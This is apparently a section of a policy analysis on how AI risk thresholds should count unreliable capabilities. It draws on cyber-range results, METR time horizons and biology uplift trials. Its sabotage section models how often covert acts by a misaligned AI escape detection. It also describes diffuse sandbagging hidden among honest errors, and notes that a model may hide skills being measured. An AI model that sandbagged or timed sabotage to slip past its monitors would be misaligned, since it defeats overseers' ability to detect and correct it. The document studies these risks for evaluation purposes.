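The highest of these rates is about 1,400 times the lowest. A framework that counted only capabilities that work at least half the time would exclude models that are easily good enough for an attacker who can retry freely. It would also include a model with about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the twenty-step plan.

### The cost of a success

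Attempts are rarely free, of course. If each one costs c to run and v to check, the average cost of a success is

(c + v) / p

Suppose a Heron run costs $50 and one in thirty succeeds. A working attack then costs $1,500 if software checks each result for free. If an expert must spend $300 worth of time checking each one, the attack costs $10,500, of which $9,000 is for the expert's time. The higher cost would deter a bored teenager but not a gang that expects to extort millions.

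If cheaper computing halves the price of a run, the cost of an attack also halves where software checks the results, but it falls by only 7 per cent where the expert checks them. An attack that was too expensive at a given success rate one year may therefore be affordable the next, and this will tend to happen first in fields like cybersecurity, where checking is cheap. Failures can also use up equipment or supplies, which raises the cost further and gives some protection against unreliable help with physical weapons.

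### When the same failure keeps happening

It is a strong assumption that repeated attempts are independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge on the first attempt will probably lack it on the twentieth too.

Three models could each succeed in 10 per cent of attempts across a large set of targets, yet give an attacker very different chances of breaking into a particular one. The first model has a one in ten chance of breaking into any target on each attempt. The second has a one in five chance against half the targets and no chance against the others. The third always breaks into a tenth of the targets and never into the rest. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts on one randomly chosen target, the chances of at least one success are 88, 49 and 10 per cent respectively.

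This kind of correlation protects an individual target much better than it protects everyone. An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can make one attempt on each of 20 targets, which gives him an 88 per cent chance of at least one success with any of the three models. So the average score may be a fair guide to the danger from extortion gangs, while the danger to a particular power grid depends on whether the model can handle that grid. The exception is when all the targets share a cause of failure, such as a security fix they have all received.

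Correlation also weakens the argument about chains. If a model repeats its mistake, three tries at a step are no better than one, and the ten-step plan's chance of success falls back from 99 to 35 per cent. A person who suggests a different approach, or a second model with different weaknesses, can restore some independence between tries. Correlation also helps defenders, because someone who catches one attempt can tell others what to look for, which raises d even for attackers who have not yet made a mistake.

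### Ten runs at a simulated network

AISI tests models repeatedly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack skills. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The technology site The Decoder reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10, and that AISI thinks human experts would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives the count for Cooling Tower and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

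The table adds the December results from the harder Zero Energy range. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from the counts.

| Model | Range | Completed runs | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
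| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and some of the improvement from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. The improvement hardly matters for an attacker who can retry, because a true rate of 30 per cent already gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. But an attacker with only one chance is twice as likely to succeed at 60 per cent as at 30 per cent.

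A partial score can also overstate what a model can do. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 but had never finished the attack. The steps evidently differ in difficulty, and a model that always stops at the same hard one gains little from more attempts. The Decoder describes a similar pattern in AISI's chart of progress against the amount of text each model processed, where older models such as GPT-4o stopped advancing early, however much longer they ran. We would expect this if their failures came from missing skills rather than bad luck.

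A model may also be unreliable at a given task for only a short time. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes to a perfect record in one generation, so evaluators never saw one that succeeded one time in ten. But nobody was defending the network, so a success rate measured there is a poor guide to how an attacker would do if the first mistake set off an alarm.

### Time horizons

METR measures reliability across tasks of very different lengths, which makes it possible to estimate how long a model's unreliable period lasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A five-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

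In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for the two horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how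 long people would need for them. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where judgment matters. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Retrying helps least with this kind of work because nobody can check the results quickly.

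### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model could explain METR's original results. It assumes that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a human would take. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

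2^(−t/T)

An agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. One reason to expect this is that a task is a chain of steps, and failure at any step could end the attempt.

The model's formula gives the horizon for any success rate. Setting it equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, so the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The 99 per cent horizon is about one-seventieth of it. An AI system with a 12-hour half-life would therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under four hours and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

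The cost per success also rises steeply with task length. A task one half-life long takes two attempts on average, while a task four half-lives long takes 16, and each of those attempts is four times as long. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the longer task costs 32 times as much per success, while a human would charge about four times as much.

Requiring a higher success rate would delay safeguards by months or years. According to Newsroom America, horizons on METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, the 80 per cent horizon would take about six and a half months (1.6 doublings) to grow by the factor of 3.1 needed to reach the present 50 per cent horizon. The 99 per cent horizon would take about two years (6.1 doublings). Suppose a threshold covers attacks that would take an expert 20 hours, and a model reaches 50 per cent success on them in January.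 A developer that waited for 80 per cent would apply the safeguards that July, and one that waited for 99 per cent would apply them in January two years later.

### Does the half-life fit?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that an agent's chance of failing probably falls as the task proceeds. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. *The Half-Life Tax* describes the analysis behind this, by Hamilton, which adds a shape parameter κ to the formula:

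2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original half-life model. Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading models range from about 0.6 to 0.9 and do not depend on the model's size. GPT-5's results fit this range. Its 80 per cent horizon was 18 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, which implies a κ of about 0.67. The half-life model predicts 32 per cent.

Each gap between crossings, in months, is divided by κ, so a smaller κ makes the gaps longer. The table compares a 50 per cent success requirement with other required success rates for the same task, assuming horizons double every four months.

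| Success rate required | Crossing date if κ = 1 | Crossing date if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 months earlier | 18 months earlier |
| 10% | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
| 80% | 6.5 months later | 11 months later |
| 99% | 24 months later | 41 months later |

If κ is below 1, occasional success at long tasks comes earlier than Ord's first model implies, and dependable success comes later. A threshold that counts a 1 per cent success rate would be reached three to five years before one that requires 99 per cent.

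The 99 per cent row is the least certain, because it takes about 300 successes without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is 99 per cent reliable, and METR's data do not contain that many tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. High-reliability horizons often fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in the model could lengthen them considerably, so the actual wait might be shorter than the table suggests.

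The gap might also be longer if progress is slower on real work than on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's internal research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If horizons on such work double every eight months instead of every four, all the gaps in the table double too.

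### OpenAI's research tasks

The internal figures Naam relies on come from agents doing OpenAI's own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By this measure, the agents' 50 per cent horizon in October was still around two or three hours, well below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison supports Naam's view that real work is harder than benchmarks.

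The same numbers allow a rough check of the half-life model, which predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Squaring October's 46 per cent gives 21 per cent for the longer tasks, but the agents achieved 35 per cent. For March, the model predicts 5 per cent, and they achieved 13 per cent. Success fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant risk of failure would imply, as Ord's correction predicts. This could also be because researchers give agents long tasks only when those tasks look suitable. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

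The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them and 25 per cent in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The lowest of these rates matters most for a threshold that requires models to replace all of a company's researchers.

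Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times. If four agents worked independently on the same task, a 46 per cent success rate would give a 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and a 25 per cent rate would give 68 per cent. But someone would then have to find the good result. Researchers complained that agents often produce poor work that needs close review before anyone can build on it, and TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. The researchers' attention may well be a tighter limit than the agents' success rate.

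### Sabotage usually gets one chance

An AI system attempting sabotage can lose the usual advantage of repeated attempts. A model that tried to corrupt a safety test inside an AI company, or to plant a flaw in its successor, would have to avoid discovery the first time, because the company could respond by withdrawing every copy of the model. When defenders catch every failure, the detection formula reduces to p. A plan that required 20 separate acts, each with a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice, would stay hidden only 36 per cent of the time. If each act had a 99 per cent chance, the plan would stay hidden 82 per cent of the time.

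Poor reliability can therefore be a reason to think a model safe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

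Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with a similar claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow. METR (2025) reasoned similarly when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

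The argument that a model is safe because it is unreliable stops holding as models improve. The half-life model implies that AI models reach 99 per cent reliability at a given task about two years after they reach 50 per cent. A company that relies on its models' unreliability may therefore have some time, but it cannot treat today's failures as lasting protection. It also has to measure very high success rates, where the evidence is thinnest, and a misaligned model would have reason to hide the skill being measured.

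In some kinds of sabotage, a model can make more mistakes and still succeed. Anthropic's report discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. No single act has to achieve much, and each can pass for an honest error. This sabotage is harder to detect in an unreliable model, because reviewers who see agents fail at half of their longer research tasks can't investigate every failure as possible sabotage. If they catch only one failed act in a hundred, a saboteur that succeeds one time in ten will probably succeed eventually, like the outside attacker in the earlier example.

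Detection also has to lead to action, so d in the formula should be the probability that someone notices a failure and then stops the model from trying again. OpenAI kept using AI agents for research after the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that notices most incidents but treats each as an isolated bug may have a much lower d than it thinks. If the harm is irreversible, detecting an attempt after it succeeds is too late, which is why Anthropic's report assesses irreversible threats separately.

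### When unreliability is itself the danger

A low success rate reduces the harm from an attack only if failures are harmless. An intruder who means to copy a hospital's billing records could instead crash the systems that its nurses depend on. If a success causes harm h and a failure causes harm f, the expected harm from one attempt is

p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a successful attempt leads to the theft, which does 10 units of harm, and a failed attempt leads to the crash, which does 100. The expected harm per attempt is 91 units at a success rate of 10 per cent and 19 units at 90 per cent. A more reliable model would therefore make each attempt less harmful on average, though it might also encourage more people to try. An evaluator who set f, the harm from a failed attempt, to zero would wrongly conclude that the more reliable model does more harm per attempt.

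Unreliability is also dangerous when people trust a model with legitimate work. The EU's Code of Practice lists a lack of performance reliability among the model tendencies that companies should consider as sources of systemic risk, separately from dangerous capabilities. The separation is sensible because the same failure rate can reduce one risk and increase another. A model that fails at one task in five is a worse tool for a burglar who has only one chance to break in, but it is also a worse guard. If a company uses that model to watch its other AI systems for sabotage, its mistakes lower d, and a saboteur then needs less skill to succeed.

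## Does an ability count if the expected user cannot get it to work?

A model's success rate also depends on who is using it. The novice thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks describe people with a little scientific training, who may be unable to use much of the information a model can provide. An evaluator can test a model's knowledge with an exam in a day, but studying what people achieve with the model takes months. Such studies have so far given less alarming results than the exams.

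### What models know

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio. Its questions cover what to do when an experiment has gone wrong, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the 322-question test and averaged 22 per cent.

That score is better than it looks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists four to ten statements and that an answer must pick out every correct one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague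 or an AI model.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with models from the first half of 2025 | 28% |
| Leading models alone, 2026 | 55–61% |

The last row comes from Hindustan Times and the others from Zhang and colleagues. Some models had outperformed the experts well before 2026. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

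Once a model outscores the experts, a company can no longer use the test to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, but the score does not show that it has. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the highest scorers, notes that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A person has to see much of what goes wrong in a laboratory, but Beam skipped the questions that need images, which left 107 of the 279 questions in the version its developers used.

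### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a harmless task. Researchers recruit people who resemble the expected attackers and randomly assign each of them to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose the model might differ from the rest, for instance by being more confident with computers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

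The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, but researchers have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now give to many queries. They must also choose an outcome to measure, such as an exam score, an expert's grade for a written plan or something the participant has physically made. A good result on one of these may be weak evidence of a good result on the others.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants, and most teams recruited whoever they could conveniently reach. The interviewees said the usual assumptions of a controlled trial fit AI badly. Researchers testing a drug can assume it stays the same throughout the trial, but an AI model may change halfway through a study, while participants get better at using it and the comparison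 group's tools improve. The public record is also incomplete, because the interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed, for commercial or security reasons.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and each worked only with models or only without them. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

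Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, an increase by a factor of roughly three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

Novices with models did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, they scored 53 per cent and the comparison group scored 58 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper on which the problem was based, so the comparison group may already have had the help that a model would otherwise have provided.

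The participants were poor judges of their own answers. Participants who reported complete confidence scored about 45 per cent on average with models and about 35 per cent without them.

### Novices at a bench

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Their tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

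The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen biological questions. Most dated from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much difference. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with models completed all three, as did five people without models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

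| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Dividing the success rate with models by the rate without them gives 0.79, as if the models had made success slightly less likely. But nine successes are too few to support any such conclusion. When successes are rare, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

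k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

and a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With four and five successes, k is about 3.7. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and obtained an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate of 6.6 per cent is about right, the models could have cut success to below 2 per cent or raised it to 17 per cent.

This formula does not include the number of participants, so a large trial in which hardly anyone succeeds still gives an imprecise estimate. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 1.20, which would still be consistent with no effect.

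Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other people also overestimated the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their median predictions were 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

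The other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models got human cells to survive about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they preregistered.

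Even the top of that range is below the gain Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks with models of about the same age. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but those differences probably do not explain all of it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory.

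### Why a model can beat experts and still not help

The writer of an exam question has already noticed the important detail, described it in technical terms and listed the possible answers. A novice in the lab has to do all of this alone.

Laboratory work also takes physical skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory, which a model cannot pass on in text. The trial offers some support for this argument, as participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

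But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. It found that only 29 of the people with models went into their last attempt with the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) finished. The original data had suggested that poor lab technique was the main problem, because 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered materials had apparently ordered the right ones, yet only 12 of the 56 (21 per cent) finished. Many of the 56, however, had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

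So much of the failure happened before anyone's manual skill mattered. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than one would expect from the 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong. Among participants with models, those who used them most were no more likely to keep cells alive, the only task with enough successes to check.

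Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice would not know it was needed.

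Tests can also use cleaner data than laboratories produce. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images.

### A newer study of written plans

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran a larger study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They asked 527 non-experts to plan a hypothetical attack within a fixed scenario and budget. One group planned with an unreleased model, another with only the internet, and a third with the internet on the first day before revising their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed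 to.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19 per cent of cases, but the people who received it did not write materially better plans. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a biological plan would end in a release was 7 per cent.

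Requiring a significant improvement in both kinds of plan is a strict standard. It protects against false alarms but misses some real effects, so "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the estimates of success are experts' guesses.

Unlike the companies' thresholds, the study includes a minimum success rate. Gupta and colleagues estimated how often known attempts at such attacks had succeeded, and asked whether the experts gave the model-assisted plans a better chance. The biological plans did not meet that rate. A historical rate is a rough benchmark, since there have been few attempts and many were not made by novices, but using one shows that a developer can set a number before seeing the results.

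### The case for waiting until novices succeed

On one reading of the novice thresholds, a model crosses the threshold only when novices who use it succeed more often than novices who don't. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since advice that leaves people no better off has not significantly helped them, however much knowledge it contains. The models of mid-2025 would then have been below a threshold for laboratory help, as far as Active Site's trial could detect, even though they beat most virologists on the exam.

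The failed forecasts are a strong argument for this reading. Experts in virology and in forecasting overestimated how much the models would help, and a framework that treats exam scores as uplift would make the same mistake. The results also led the forecasters to lower their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected slow progress too, predicting that if the trial were repeated with new models, 7 per cent of the novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

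It is hard to decide what counts as a negative result. Active Site's trial did not show that models gave no help. Its confidence interval included a doubling of the success rate, so the trial could not rule out a benefit that some developers might consider dangerous. A developer who wants to wait for novices to succeed therefore has to say in advance how large a benefit a trial must be able to exclude. Otherwise, trials with the fewest participants and the hardest tasks will seem the most reassuring, because they are the least able to detect a benefit.

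### The case against waiting

On the other reading, the ability counts once the model has it, because the user's difficulties may be temporary. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results were published nearly eight months later. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a METR post that AI companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. A year after the trial ended, Anthropic said that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Hindustan Times. A trial of mid-2025 models cannot show what a novice would achieve with Fable 5. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, but the models it tests will probably also be out of date by the time the results appear.

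Users can also improve while the model stays the same. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend months learning what works and could also read what other people have learned.

Better software around a model may help even a user who learns nothing. METR notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models, working as agents, could choose and run specialist biological software that normally requires an expert. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked to name a suitable program for a given function, but the models did worse when the question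 described a realistic project. They could run the two programs in the study, though most could not do so consistently. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such software usable by non-experts.

Which reading is right depends largely on why novices fail. If they lack bench skills, a better model will help little until they have practised, and a trial's findings should hold for some time. If the advice is wrong, the next model may correct it as soon as it is released. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues points to both causes. About half of the participants who had ordered materials for the DNA task failed because of bad choices, and most of those who chose correctly still failed at the bench.

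This also means that a trial in which novices fail goes out of date faster than one in which they succeed. Later models are rarely worse at biology, so a success with an old model is still a warning, but a failure is much weaker evidence about what novices could do with the next model.

To deal with the delay, METR's post suggests that companies keep using quick tests for each release while independent teams run trials perhaps twice a year to check what the quick tests' results mean. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the cost range of the better biology exams. The arrangement works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for an open-weight model. The post also separates the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to apply them. Good safeguards take months to build, so a company that starts only when a trial finds uplift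 will be late.

### What a skilled evaluator can get out of a model

Evaluators generally look for the most a model can do, not what the average user gets from it, partly because they cannot know who the users will be. If thousands of people might try to misuse a model, some will be better at it than the participants in any trial. Their methods can also spread, since anyone can copy in a minute the instructions that an expert may have taken a month to find.

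The gap between a model's best performance and what ordinary users get from it can be large. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 49 per cent on a molecular biology test, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. On another biology test, the figures were 61 and 42 per cent. Novices with models beat the best model on a general exam, 28 per cent to 21, but a few participants had found questions from that exam online.

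On written tests, this gap may not last long. A novice can close most of it by pasting in the question and copying the answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models did better. On such tests, the model's own score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what ordinary users could soon achieve.

Someone working in a laboratory has to work out what to ask the model. An evaluator who writes a precise question, recognises the best of ten answers and steers the model away from a dead end contributes a good deal of expertise, so the result reflects the abilities of both the evaluator and the model. It overstates what a lone novice would achieve if he could not buy, copy or automate the evaluator's part, but it may be about right for a group that includes a trained biologist. If the evaluator records each piece of help, readers can judge which parts the expected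 attacker could replace.

Experts can also fail to produce a working protocol with a model's help. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with PhDs who used Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than people who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

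Evaluators usually remove a model's safeguards before testing it, so their results can overstate what ordinary users would get. In 2025 this mattered less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and about 90 per cent of participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

### Which user should a test assume?

A small change in the assumed user can change whether an ability counts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Very few of the many people with the skill have the motive. Novice thresholds address the fear that models will give the skill to people who have only the motive.

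Novices are not necessarily the most dangerous users. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees may have a better chance of benefiting from models. There are far fewer of them than novices, so more skilled users have a higher P and a lower N in the expected-harm formula. Joe Torres, a co-author of Active Site's trial, says the field still lacks good data on whether models give the most help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are good at using AI.

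Even among novices, the average success rate may be the wrong thing to measure. Success in Active Site's trial was concentrated in a few people. At least 5 per cent of each group did well at both assembling DNA and producing the virus, but only 2 or 3 per cent would have if success at the two tasks were unrelated. A model that doubled the success rate of the most able tenth of novices and did nothing for the rest would barely change the average, though that tenth are the ones to worry about. A trial would need to be much larger to detect this effect.

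Researchers and companies also define "novice" differently. Active Site admitted nobody with more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Zhang and colleagues included people who could program and some who had experience of testing AI models. For their biological plans, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. A model could therefore pass Amazon's test and still be over Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because the test excluded biology graduates, who fit Anthropic's description of the user exactly.

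## Does a suppressed or damaged capability still count?

The novices in Active Site's trial struggled while using models whose abilities were intact. In other cases, the model itself is weak because its developer suppressed a dangerous ability or something damaged it. The test score can be equally low whether the ability is permanently gone or an outsider could restore it in an afternoon with a rented computer.

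### Five causes of a low score

A model that refuses to answer usually still has the ability. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and taught it some biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

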